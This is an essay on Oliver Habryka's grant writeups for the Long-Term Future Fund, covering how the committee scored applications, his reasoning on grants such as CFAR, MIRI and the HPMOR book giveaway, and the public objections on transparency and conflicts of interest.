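# Oliver Habryka's Long-Term Future Fund grant writeups and funding philosophy

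## The fund, its public reports and Habryka's part in them

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and gave them, mostly as small grants, to people and projects trying to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, especially from artificial intelligence. It ran from 2017 to August 2026, and for most of that time a committee chose the grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, joined the committee in late 2018. After each round, the fund published a payout report, a public post listing and explaining the grants. The explanation of a single grant is called a writeup, and it normally appears under the name of the committee member (the fund manager) who wrote it. Habryka's writeups were often several times as long as his colleagues', and they discussed both his doubts and the project's merits at length.

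### Donors, legal position and two communities

The fund was part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with the resources they have. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, ran a donation platform called EA Funds, with separate funds for global health, animal welfare, the EA community and the long-term future. Donors gave to a fund, and its managers chose the recipients.

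Many of the donors were individuals in the movement, some of them "earning to give", or taking well-paid work in order to donate. A single gift could change the fund's size suddenly, as when about $715,000 arrived without warning in early 2019. Some people supported the fund without much thought because the donation website suggested a default split between the funds. In September 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund reported that some surveyed donors had been surprised by how many AI grants it made, and that EA Funds now made people opt in to each fund. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022.

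The committee recommended grants to CEA, which legally made them and could refuse them. In its forum post for the April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) said CEA would check whether a grant fitted CEA's charitable objectives and was logistically feasible. Most grants passed easily. According to EA Funds' August 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the awkward ones were grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy.

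Habryka came to the fund from the neighbouring rationality community, which formed around LessWrong, studies how to reason better and has a strong interest in AI risk. Two of its organisations appear often in the writeups. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first groups to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Both existed before they developed close ties with EA, and both received LTFF money before and during Habryka's time at the fund.

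### The complaints of 2018

For its first year and a half the fund had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, whose main job was making grants at Open Philanthropy. In July 2018 a community member named Evan criticized this arrangement in an EA Forum post, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*. Since its launch in February 2017 the LTFF had made one grant of about $14,000, and it held more than $1 million. The managers of the global health and animal funds also worked at Open Philanthropy, but they had paid out $1.5 million and $750,000 respectively that spring and had answered donors' questions in public.

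Beckstead lacked the time to vet small new projects, and he thought that badly vetted ones could do harm, for instance by representing important ideas poorly or by continuing after they had failed and keeping better projects out. He could use Open Philanthropy, which had far more money, for most of the grants he did want to make. So he planned to use the LTFF about once a year, largely for organisations he already knew. Each of these points was sensible, but together they left the fund without much of a purpose, since small donors were paying for judgement that a large foundation was already acting on. The fund's web page had also told donors that its manager would likely go on funding newer organisations, wording he later regretted.

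The August payout made things worse. Across the LTFF and the EA community fund, Beckstead gave over $1 million to five well-known organisations, including MIRI and CFAR, and justified it in a paragraph and four bullet points. One anonymous person wondered "whether this was a joke or a calculated insult to the EA community". Others said anyone would have guessed the recipients. Evan did not accuse Beckstead of bad faith, and after their exchange mostly blamed CEA for telling donors one thing while Beckstead planned another. But the critics fairly clearly wanted the fund to have people with time to look at small, unfamiliar projects, and to give reasons for its grants that donors could examine.

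### The new committee, and Habryka on it

That autumn CEA replaced the single manager with a team. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* lists Matt Fallshaw, a software entrepreneur who had helped host the original LessWrong, as chair, with Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Habryka as members. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation. CEA expected a team to put more effort into each grant and have a wider reach through its members' personal networks. It also expected more detailed grant writeups, so publishing reasons was part of the plan from the start and not just Habryka's own habit.

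Habryka had previously worked at CEA, and by then he was working on LessWrong and its sister site for technical research, the AI Alignment Forum. He managed the fund as a volunteer. In a public question session hosted by the Long-Term Future Fund (2018) that December, he estimated that he had spent about 12 hours investigating applications for the first round. He expected to settle at three to four hours a week, with peaks of about 15 hours a week four times a year, and guessed that this was more than the other managers would spend. A questioner in the same session calculated that five managers, each volunteering 150 hours a year, would put in 750 hours, worth $225,000 at $300 an hour, which might be a quarter of the money they were giving away.

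Habryka outlasted all four of the others. Fallshaw stepped down in mid-2019 and Wage became chair, according to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). Zhu left in early 2020. The following winter, EA Funds ran a new appointment process in which existing managers could reapply. Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere's *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021) lists the resulting LTFF team as Asya Bergal (chair), Adam Gleave and Habryka. He was one of six authors of the fund's 2023 report, and EA Funds still called him a fund member in August 2026. These records suggest one unbroken term of nearly eight years, but they would not reveal a leave of absence between 2023 and 2026. His level of activity also varied, and in April 2020 he wrote that he was cutting back his time on the fund.

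### The payout reports

The Long-Term Future Fund's own reports, which go by the month of the round, give these totals:

- *November 2018*: $95,500. A short joint rationale, with no separate writeups by Habryka.
- *April 2019*: $875,150 to 21 grantees. Long writeups by Habryka.
- *August 2019*: $415,697 to 13 grantees. Long writeups by Habryka.
- *November 2019*: $466,000 to 15 grantees. Habryka (2019) explained all of them, briefly. (His text puts the total at $471,000, but the grants in his list add up to the smaller figure.)
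- *April 2020*: $488,350 to 13 grantees. Four short writeups by Habryka. (Here the listed grants add up to $552,900.)
- *September 2020*: $394,200 to 12 grantees. Fairly long writeups by Habryka on four of them.
- *November 2020*: up to $505,000 to 10 grantees.
- *May 2021*: $1,650,795 to 27 grantees. Long writeups by Habryka again, partly made up of quotations from his earlier ones.

The series continued with a report in December 2021 and then a single report covering January 2022 to April 2023. For that last report, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to describe their grants publicly. The two reports from spring and summer 2019 are the best place to start reading Habryka's full-length writeups, because he had less time for the later reports.

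The first report, *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018), was published under the names of all five managers, before the committee's members wrote separately. It gave each of five grants a paragraph. The managers called a summer school on AI safety promising partly because of "private knowledge some of us have about participants", but did not say whose knowledge or what it was. The report told donors more than they had been getting, but still gave outsiders little basis for disputing the decisions.

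### April 2019: who wrote what

The next round was almost ten times as large. Applications had been open for about a month when the $715,000 donation came in, and the committee reopened them for another two weeks. After voting and discussion, it recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150. They ranged from $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis, who wanted to study AI safety before starting a doctorate, to $150,000 for CFAR.

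The manager who was most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, if that person had the time. By the headings in the post, the work divided like this:

| Manager | Writeups | Sum recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habryka | 15 | $649,000 |
| Wage | 4 | $166,250 |
| Zhu | 3 | $90,000 |
| Toner | 1 | $17,900 |

Habryka therefore wrote the writeups for grants that made up about 70% of the money. Commenters at the time mentioned 14 writeups, but the headings list 15. The 70% share shows who argued for the grants in public and roughly indicates who championed them inside the committee. It does not mean that he controlled 70% of the budget, because the other members had a say on every grant.

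Habryka posted the report on the EA Forum and was the natural person to answer for all of it, but Zhu and Wage wrote some of the grant writeups. Three of the more puzzling grants were Zhu's. Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo each received $30,000 for what Zhu called deconfusion research, an attempt to clear up the basic concepts of AI safety. One project used tools from theoretical biology, and another used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for all three grants, saying that the research looked promising and that every conversation with the applicant had taught Zhu a good deal about AI safety. Researchers at MIRI would assess the results. Zhu also mentioned having founded a company with Srinivasan. Wage's writeups were shorter still. Wage supported Shahar Avin's request for $40,000 for role-play exercises on AI strategy by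 citing Avin's past work and recommendations from several unnamed people whom the committee trusted.

CEA did not fund two of the 23 recommendations, both of them Habryka's, which reduced the total to $875,150. One was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor who wanted to work on preventing burnout. The Long-Term Future Fund later explained that her request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The committee recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA rejected it as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor then paid for Lee's project. The other recommendation was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give mathematics olympiad contestants copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Eliezer Yudkowsky's long fan novel meant to teach scientific thinking. CEA was still deciding on that grant when a private donor paid for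 it.

### What the writeups were for

Habryka opened his part of the April 2019 report by explaining what he wanted it to do. He thought that funders in EA, usually for lack of time, gave little feedback to the organisations they supported or turned down. So he would try to give "the real reasons" that had convinced him, along with his biggest hesitations and enough of his background thinking for readers to understand his future decisions. For some grants, he said, other arguments would be easier to follow or to defend in public, but he had left those out in favour of the reasons that had actually persuaded him. He apologised in advance that the result would be hard to understand in places. He said much the same in August.

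The writeups give Habryka's reasons, though he did not write every sentence himself. In the August report, he explained that he had produced the writeups for both rounds with Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong. They discussed the grants at length, divided them up, wrote separate first drafts and then revised the text until it matched Habryka's own thinking.

The grant to Tegan McCaslin is an example of this policy in practice. McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and asked for $30,000 to do independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. Habryka told readers he had recommended the grant to give someone who had already earned people's trust enough money to find the right job without having to take the first one that paid. He thought the little he had read of McCaslin's research looked promising, but said this was not why he had recommended the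 grant, though it would have been the obvious public argument for it. If McCaslin came back in six months for more solo research, he would want to read the work properly first.

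## How Habryka judged an application

The committee had about a month to review almost 100 applications for the April 2019 round. Habryka described the procedure in the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's April post. The committee put every application into a large spreadsheet with a column for each manager and for the two advisers, Beckstead and Vollmer. Each person worked mostly alone, scoring applications from −5 to +5 and abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The committee then held several video calls to discuss every application that at least one person liked. Between calls, managers interviewed some applicants and contacted references. Habryka also met colleagues one at a time to work through deeper disagreements, such as how much of the money should go to individuals. Scores changed a good deal, and by the end almost every successful application had at least two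 fairly strong supporters.

Habryka and some of the other managers disliked the results. He thought the scoring favored grants that everyone found vaguely good and nobody was excited about. To take a made-up example, an application that four managers rate at +1 and a fifth rates at +2 would beat one that a single manager rates at +5 and the rest rate at zero.

Halfway through, the committee tried budgets. Each manager proposed one list of grants worth 15% of the available money and another worth 45%. Grants on a manager's 15% list went ahead mostly on that manager's judgement, unless a colleague vetoed them. The committee then added up the 45% proposals until the money ran out. At 15% of the final total, the smaller allowance would have been about $138,000, slightly less than the CFAR grant. Habryka wrote up grants worth about 70% of the money, more than his two allowances combined, so his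 colleagues must have used some of their allowances on the same grants.

The two methods produced nearly the same list, except that using budgets added one grant and removed another. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the managers had already spent weeks persuading each other before they tried the second one.

The Long-Term Future Fund still used scores in some form in December 2020, when it held another public question session with Wage, Toner, Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. According to one reply, an application needed a score of 2.5 to be funded. Later, the fund assigned each application to one "principal investigator", who assessed its benefits and drawbacks. The fund also said it tried to be very willing to fund weird things if its grantmakers' inside views (their own detailed models of how a project would work) favoured them, which is close to the purpose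 of the 15% lists.

### The person and the research

Alex Turner was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who wanted to spend less time teaching and more on AI alignment. The previous summer he had proposed an impact measure, a formula for how much an AI system changes its surroundings, which designers could use to limit the system. With a good impact measure, an AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible would make only a few thousand.

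Habryka thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to help much with the core problems of alignment, and other researchers he had talked to agreed. He still recommended a $30,000 grant to Turner because of how Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong, and publicly asked what to study next. He had also started on open problems long before finishing the usual background reading, and had quickly produced new results. Habryka wanted other people to do the same.

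Habryka admired Turner's methods, but he thought he would have refused the grant or made it smaller if some alignment researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about impact measures. He worried about drawing attention away from better approaches and about bringing "somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions" into the field. On the research itself he was "mostly deferring", because he didn't spend enough time on alignment to put much weight on his own view.

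This makes it unusually easy to tell which of the writeup's judgments readers could check. They could check Habryka's opinion of Turner's working habits on LessWrong, but not the opinion of the research, because Habryka did not name the people he relied on for it.

He deferred even more on the grant to Jacob L., who received $27,000 to build a private forecasting platform for AI researchers. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, had already looked into the project, and Jacob L. had turned to the LTFF only because of logistical problems with other funders. Habryka therefore did not assess the grant in detail.

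### Runway

Habryka justified the McCaslin grant with two general claims about runway, the time someone can keep going before the money runs out. The first, taken from Y Combinator's advice to startup founders, was that it's easier to move someone with proven skill and trust to new work than to find someone new. An equally able outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. The second was that organisations working on existential risk had long been short of money and paid little, so when a job didn't work out, their staff had little savings and little time to learn from the failure or build new skills.

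In the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, Habryka extended this reasoning to someone who already had a place. Sören Mindermann, a doctoral student at Oxford, received $36,982 to roughly double a £15,000 stipend for about two years. Mindermann wrote in the application that the low stipend meant compromising on taxis, food, housing and health care, and that more money would make the research more productive. Habryka agreed that low salaries forced people in the field into bad trade-offs. He was not very excited about the FHI team that helped supervise the doctorate, but he trusted several people at FHI and had a good impression of Mindermann from his own time at CEA.

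The argument about savings would apply just as well to a stranger. The one about trust favours people who are already inside the community.

### Tools for thinking together

Habryka had chosen to work on online forums because he thought better platforms could help people make intellectual progress, and he gave the same reason for funding forecasting tools. He believed people trying to improve the long-term future were still confused about which problems to solve and what would count as progress, and that they needed ways for many people to work on a question together and record how far they had got.

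Ozzie Gooen received $70,000 to hire a software engineer for Foretold, a forecasting application that could handle full probability distributions. Gooen had built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which each cell holds a distribution. Habryka thought Guesstimate was innovative and very well made, but it had attracted few users and little interest from industry. PredictionBook, built by a team under Fallshaw, the fund's chair, had run into the same problem. So Habryka's main worry about Foretold was whether anyone would use it. He was reluctant to conclude much from the earlier failures, because he expected many failed projects on the way to a good platform, and the Good Judgment Project, another forecasting platform, seemed to have plenty of regular forecasters.

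Metaculus, a public forecasting site with about 10,000 registered users, also received $70,000, but it had asked for $150,000. Nobody worked on it full-time. Habryka believed that projects like this usually need one "core champion", and he hoped the grant would help Metaculus hire one. If it found someone competent, he could imagine recommending the full amount. Gooen's application had much the same purpose, but Gooen was working on his project, had Habryka's confidence, and received everything he asked for.

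One commenter asked why the fund didn't buy a share in Gooen's project instead of making a donation. Habryka replied that the technology might work best as a nonprofit, and that he wasn't sure a charity could legally hold the stake. Gooen answered that he had once hoped to make a business out of Guesstimate, but that most of the versions that would sell, such as a tool for real estate, would have been of little use to effective altruists.

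### Scarce skills

Robert Miles makes videos explaining AI alignment. Habryka recommended a $39,000 grant to Miles largely because he knew of nobody else in the field who had put serious effort into getting good at video. Videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, and his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, often passed 100,000. Habryka liked that Miles presented AI safety as a set of technical problems, did not sort machine learning researchers into good and bad ones, and talked to researchers about which ideas needed better explanations.

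In the previous round, Miles had asked for money to make videos for RAISE, a project Habryka was sceptical of. Habryka now advised him to concentrate on his own videos, but left him free to work with RAISE if he thought that more valuable. One commenter suggested that the fund or MIRI could make such videos faster and for much less. Others answered that Miles already had the mathematical background, production skills and audience, and that $39,000 for a year of his work was cheap. Their answer seems right, because an organisation starting from nothing would have had to find or train someone like him.

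In August Habryka explained that he could choose only among the people who applied, and that he had many ideas for projects he would have preferred to fund. He often funded a project because it was one of the few available of a type he considered important, as long as it passed "a moderate bar for quality". He gave the example of Orpheus Lummis, whom the fund had paid in 2018 to run an AI safety "unconference" in Montreal. Habryka thought the event would be valuable even if Lummis ran it only moderately well. He also warned readers not to conclude from his criticisms that he disliked the grants. He was very positive about them overall, although he guessed very roughly that the August round was 25% less cost-effective than the one in April.

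### MIRI and the funding gap

Habryka had few doubts about MIRI. He considered its staff exceptionally competent and pointed to one result that had surprised him, an algorithm that learns reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements before anyone can prove them. He also gave weight to MIRI's supporters, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Because MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it brought little money or status, he expected MIRI to often be right when it did something strange that he couldn't understand. Trusting an organisation in this way is risky, because it makes bad decisions harder to recognise.

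Even so, he recommended only $50,000. MIRI's finances were solid, and he thought an extra dollar would do less there than elsewhere. Funders in EA commonly reasoned this way, filling one organisation's funding gap and then moving on to the next. Habryka said this approach had helped many small organisations get started, but he wasn't sure it was correct.

He expected impact to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, probably log-normal, in which a few projects do far more good than a typical one. He also thought that much of a project's value comes from things that stay the same as it grows, such as its core staff, its philosophy and the problem it has chosen. If so, the best organisation could remain the best place for money long after its most urgent needs are covered. Suppose a typical project produces one unit of good per dollar and the best one produces 20. Even if extra money becomes 90%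 less effective at the best project, each extra dollar there still does twice as much good as a dollar at the typical project.

Habryka then gave reasons to hesitate. To use the argument, a funder has to know which projects are in the tail, and he had "a lot of trouble" putting bounds on his own uncertainty about this. In the example, if the best project's true figure is 5 rather than 20, the same 90% fall leaves half a unit per dollar, and the typical project is the better choice. He also thought that spreading money around helps funders learn. If they can judge a kind of work only after an organisation has done it for years, they need to support a range of organisations to find out what works.

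Habryka also worried about the effect of the money itself. An organisation with more than it can use may hire too many people or lose its focus. A large sum can also raise the stakes of internal conflicts, harm the wider field and attract people who want to exploit the organisation. Habryka did not try to quantify these risks. He said he was confused about the value of giving MIRI more and would think about it before the next round. The $50,000 grant therefore followed the usual practice about funding gaps, even though he had just given reasons to doubt that practice.

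### CFAR

Habryka's case for giving CFAR $150,000 began with its introductory workshops, which he thought had done a lot of good, most of all by spreading habits of good discussion. His example was Double Crux, in which two people who disagree look for a further claim that would change both their minds. He thought it possible that most of the value of the EA and rationality communities came from shared standards like this. The early arguments for AI risk, for instance, were hard to test by experiment and depended on an audience willing to take philosophical reasoning seriously. He also credited the workshops, without giving figures, with making some participants much better at their work and with drawing people on the edge of the community into close contact with others working on existential risk.

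Habryka was much less sure about CFAR's future. The founding staff and many other early employees, including Julia Galef and Andrew Critch, had left, and he expected organisations to get a lot worse when this happens. (He had also listed Anna Salamon as less involved, but after talking to her he added that he was no longer certain.) The current staff did not seem excited about the introductory workshops, which he considered one of CFAR's best ways to have a large impact. They also seemed to care more about personal productivity than about finding out what is true, and CFAR was struggling to attract talented people.

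Habryka decided in favour of the grant largely because CFAR was short of cash. It had cancelled its autumn fundraiser because it had made serious mistakes over a decision by a community dispute panel it had set up, and it wanted to investigate them before asking for donations. Habryka thought this was the right choice, but without a grant CFAR might have to dismiss much of its staff. It was also supplying instructors for programmer workshops, run jointly with MIRI, that he liked. He had not had time to work out where CFAR was heading, and $150,000 seemed enough to prevent drastic steps until the next grant round.

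Commenters wondered why CFAR should get a large grant with no conditions when it had so many problems. One asked whether a smaller grant might push it towards covering its basic costs from workshop fees. Another wanted the fund to insist on staff cuts. A CFAR donor argued that supporting itself was the wrong goal, because free workshops could reach influential AI researchers outside the community.

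Habryka answered that outsiders often ask for changes that seem easy but are hard for good reasons. He added that conditions on a grant can lead an organisation to do the minimum and hide the rest. He preferred to give money without conditions and say clearly what would earn another grant. He planned to talk to most of CFAR's staff in the following weeks, and expected then to propose changes tied to funding, decide that CFAR needed no more money from the LTFF, or conclude that its current plans deserved support.

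That August the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, but did not have to pay it because CFAR got the money elsewhere. Habryka still wanted CFAR to be more open and easier for outsiders to assess. He was wary of pushing this too far, because he thought standardised testing had damaged schools by making them concentrate on what they could measure. In the discussion that followed, a critic proposed giving CFAR a few tens of thousands of dollars to put its teaching online and then compare readers with workshop participants in a randomised trial. Habryka was open to helping, but he predicted that written material would do little on its own, since even many established people in EA had never read the basics. The critic came to agree in part, but still wanted evidence. The critic's proposal was a good one, because the fund had now twice recommended $150,000 based on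 what Habryka had seen and heard.

### Did applicants need to know the managers?

When someone asked why the fund had rejected so many April applications, Habryka gave several reasons. Some plans seemed likely to fail or had risks that the applicant hadn't considered. Others looked good, but he couldn't judge the applicant without spending time he didn't have. He said this probably explained why so many grantees had already had some contact with the committee. A commenter found this understandable but "very unfortunate", and wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, was not a key part of getting a grant.

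Habryka replied that he had never interacted directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up, including the applicant who wanted to give away copies of HPMOR. Indirect connections mattered more, as did a record of good judgement in public discussions online. One applicant had been referred by the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Habryka knew only from his writing and a single email exchange, and the referral counted in that person's favour. Habryka also denied that he met grantees at parties, which he mostly avoided. He had worked with many people in the community, and he thought he learned more about someone from a few hours of solving a problem together than from an interview, where the applicant is trying to look good. He was the only manager living full-time in the San Francisco Bay Area, and CEA had chosen the team partly because its members knew different people.

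Assessing a stranger properly would take at least five more hours, and often ten, for interviews, references and a closer look at the plan. Without that work, Habryka expected the average grant to do more harm than good. He put the total at 250 to 500 hours for about 50 serious candidates. That was a month's work for two or three people, and all the managers were volunteers.

One commenter thought it was reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to give away almost $1 million. Habryka answered that the few people with a record of good judgement in this area already had demanding jobs, so requiring more hours would lead to worse decisions. He was considering a part-time assistant. He added that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing at least $100 million a year, so the LTFF was putting in more effort per dollar. That comparison doesn't help much, because a $20,000 grant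 to an unknown person can take as long to check as a far larger one, and the number of hours matters to the applicant, not their ratio to the budget.

The objection therefore holds in a weaker form. Applicants did not need to know Habryka, but an applicant with a good plan could still lose out if they had no mutual contacts and no public record. The six grantees he hadn't met don't show how common this was, because nobody in the discussion said how many complete strangers applied or how many of them succeeded.

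The fund also made no grants below $10,000, and the same commenter worried that people would learn to ask for more than they needed. Habryka defended the minimum with an estimate of what it cost CEA to process a grant. He assumed one and a half employees who could each earn $150,000 elsewhere, and added about $18,000 each for tax on their CEA salaries. That makes $252,000 a year, or roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per grant, and he guessed that one additional grant would cost about half as much. A commenter who counted the salaries and only a tenth of the lost earnings got $112,500 a year, but Habryka preferred his own method.

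Neither figure justifies a $10,000 minimum. As another commenter pointed out, a grant is worth making if its benefit exceeds the money given plus the cost of processing it. A $5,000 project that does $50,000 worth of good is well worth funding, even with $2,000 of overhead.

### Friends, housemates and employers

A committee that relies on personal knowledge will often be judging friends and colleagues. In 2019 the managers handled these conflicts of interest informally. Habryka explained after the August round that anyone who saw a possible conflict left a note beside the application in the spreadsheet, and the others considered whether the manager concerned should stay out of the vote. Up to then they had always agreed with that manager's own opinion. Any member could veto a grant. If the conflicted vote had affected the result, the public writeup mentioned the conflict. The committee had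 no precise definition of a conflict, though CEA was drafting stricter rules about managers who recommended grants to their own organisations.

CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, which technically made Habryka a CFAR employee, and he added a note about this to the April writeup. He said that LessWrong raised its own money and that he felt free to criticise CFAR, but that working one floor away made him a little more reluctant to be harsh about individuals. His long list of doubts about CFAR makes it believable that he felt free to criticise it, though familiarity could still have made him more willing to keep it going.

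The clearest conflict of interest in the April round was the $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house as Habryka. Flexman planned to work with John Salvatier, a researcher trying to find ways for experts in different fields to pass on their skills. Salvatier had asked for money to hire Flexman, but Habryka decided to fund Flexman directly so that he could move to other research if the collaboration didn't suit him.

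Habryka told readers he was more hesitant about the grant to Flexman than about most of the others. The committee had made it mainly on his recommendation, he lived with Flexman, and he had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's ability that an outsider could verify. He weighed this against Salvatier's strong endorsement, his own and other people's impression that Flexman could become an excellent generalist researcher, and the low risk of serious harm. When a commenter asked for more detail, he said Flexman had managed a small hedge fund, done research at Brown University and scored well in forecasting tournaments.

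Some of those facts would have been useful in the writeup, where readers had only the word of a housemate and a prospective collaborator. The committee handled a similar case somewhat better in August, when Zhu recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn, who was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him. The Long-Term Future Fund published a separate assessment by Habryka below Zhu's. Habryka also knew Lynn, but he could point to Lynn's success in mathematics olympiads and his work on two summer programmes for gifted students.

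## Publishing the reasons and answering objections

The April 2019 post drew more than 180 comments, and Habryka answered many of them. One reader of the thread picked out four grants that several people had objected to without getting a settled answer. Together they came to $138,000, about 15% of the money recommended, and included $28,000 for copies of HPMOR.

### The case for the HPMOR grant

Mikhail Yagudin wanted to give the book to contestants at two school mathematics competitions, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. The organisers would hand it out as a prize to about 650 people. The budget allowed $43 a set, which Yagudin said in the comments was an upper limit. He expected the Kyiv sets, each with four hardback volumes and about 2,000 pages in all, to cost $34 to $40.

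In the Long-Term Future Fund's April post, Habryka split the case into three questions, starting with what HPMOR does to its readers. He said a substantial number of the community's top people had joined because of the book and credited it with much of their approach to the long-term future. They included some of the round's grantees and grantmakers. He thought the book worked because readers see inside the minds of characters who form hypotheses, make predictions and drop the hypotheses that fail, and because real findings about genetics and biased reasoning drive the plot. An attentive reader can also work out the ending in advance, which he thought was good practice for treating the real world as understandable.

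He then considered whether this was the right audience. He believed that olympiads select strongly for intelligence, and more weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and that the contestants were young enough to change their plans. He had liked the students he met through SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers. When someone asked why he preferred mathematics to science or engineering, he answered that inspired readers could go on to SPARC or its European counterpart, ESPR, and that mathematical skill was more useful for problems like AI alignment. A commenter cited Agarwal and Gaule (2018), who found that the international olympiad's gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as PhD graduates of the top ten American mathematics programmes. But gold medallists would be a small minority of the 650.

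The last question was whether the team could carry out the project. Habryka didn't know Yagudin, had little information about his team and had received no strong endorsement of it. He called this "the weakest link in the argument". He was reassured that the team was working with SPARC, which gave out similar books, and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. He also thought little could go badly wrong.

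The first answer looks weaker than Habryka allowed. People who changed careers after reading HPMOR are easy to find in the rationality community, but those it didn't affect are mostly outside that community and harder to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300,000 people have read the book and 300 of them now do important work because of it. At that rate, 650 copies would produce fewer than one such person on average, at a cost of about $43,000 per person. This could still be a bargain, and olympiad contestants might well do better than the average reader, but people often don't read books they didn't choose. Publishing even a rough estimate like this would have given critics something specific to dispute.

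### Objections to the books

A commenter called Morgan wrote the longest attack, saying the grant fell short of the standard of evidence that EA promises. Morgan argued that *The Life You Can Save* or *Doing Good Better*, two popular introductions to the movement, would be cheaper and more relevant for bringing contestants into EA, and that a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free. Morgan added that if the aim was to teach reasoning, olympiad contestants needed it less than almost anyone.

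Yagudin replied that he couldn't swap in another book. The organisers had agreed to give out HPMOR largely because they had read it themselves, and he didn't think they would give out the others as prizes. He also corrected Morgan, who thought EA Russia had promised the books before it had the money. Yagudin had only asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor.

Ben Pace, who had helped Habryka produce the writeups, addressed the point about reasoning. At Oxford he had known many students who could calculate very well but couldn't apply the mathematics, or even say precisely what they had done. He thought the grant was one of the safest bets on the list. Habryka had formed a similar view at SPARC events, and he thought improving the judgement of a few exceptional people could be worth a great deal. This is a decent argument that contestants have something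 left to learn, but a much weaker one that they would learn it from a novel.

Others rejected Morgan's first aim altogether. One commenter said that nobody should be trying to persuade olympiad contestants to join EA, and that it would be fine if they thought for themselves and found major flaws in it. Habryka agreed that recruiting school students would be "actively bad". He said HPMOR was suitable because people would take it as a good read, whereas the other books would look like advocacy. In the writeup he had also stressed respecting the contestants' autonomy and putting no social pressure on them, and he relied on the competitions' experience of looking after minors.

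The distinction between recruiting students and giving them a good book is fair, but the plan did some of both. Part of Habryka's case for HPMOR was that it had brought people into the community, and the application proposed adding a leaflet about EA and rationality.

Some critics expected contestants to find the book badly written, or to dislike fan fiction, and to think worse of EA as a result. Habryka answered that the sets would not explicitly mention EA, and that HPMOR was already fairly well known among olympiad contestants. His second point slightly weakens the case for the grant, because contestants who already know the book have less to gain from a free copy. Another person thought the giveaway was harmless but publicizing it was dangerous, so the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all.

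Several readers thought 2,000 pages would scare people off, and one suggested a booklet of the first 17 chapters. Habryka estimated that the full set would cost about $30 more per person, and he valued a good first impression on a top contestant at more than $50. He thought a full set would feel like a real prize, and its owner could lend it out. He had lent his own copy to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the book if given only a link or a few chapters. He still considered the choice a close call, and he liked a suggestion to divide the text into six shorter volumes. Yagudin had no time to experiment before Kyiv, but said he would think about the suggestions for 2020.

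### Evidence that is hard to convey

The dispute over these details reflected a disagreement about what a funder owes its donors. Habryka thought grantmakers should support whatever they believe will do the most good, even when some of their evidence is hard to communicate. He thought they should then work hard to explain what they can and look for counterarguments. He pointed out that the HPMOR writeup was among his three longest of the round. He thought it would explain his reasons to someone who knew the field, though it might not convince a completely independent observer.

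The first half of this seems right, since a fund that paid only for what it could prove in public would have to refuse most early projects. But a manager with poor judgement could follow the same rule just as sincerely and write just as frankly. A donor reading about HPMOR could check that the book was popular, but not who the "top people" were or how often Habryka had been right about similar bets. Only results over many grants could show how good his judgement was, and Habryka said in the same thread that the fund lacked the time for proper follow-ups. He expected to look back at a grant mainly when its recipient applied again, which might never happen with a one-off gift of books.

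Morgan also complained that EA recommended its funds to newcomers as the standard way to give while using them for risky bets. Habryka guessed that most donors wanted the managers to feel free to take risks, but he wasn't confident. He noted that the fund's page listed its interest in early-stage projects as the first reason not to donate, and he offered to suggest clearer wording to his colleagues. Morgan's complaint was reasonable in the case of donors who had simply accepted the website's default split.

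### Lauren Lee and the charge of sinecures

Lauren Lee had taught at CFAR for about two years and asked for $20,000 to try new projects, including work on preventing burnout. Habryka partly repeated the argument about runway he had made for McCaslin, and applied it to people who leave an organisation after long periods of stress and need time to recover. He also wanted Lee to keep publishing what she had learned about reasoning. He didn't know her well enough to judge her work on rationality, so he relied on several people he trusted.

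One commenter told the fund not to use its large gift "to provide sinecures to people 'in the community'". Habryka called this person's attack on a whole list of grants quite uncharitable, but said it contained really good questions. A more careful critic was happy for the fund to take chances on newcomers but expected more concrete results from someone with two years in the field. This critic also asked why a former CFAR employee was better placed than CFAR to offer CFAR-like services, and said organisations had a history of setting a lower bar for people in the Bay Area.

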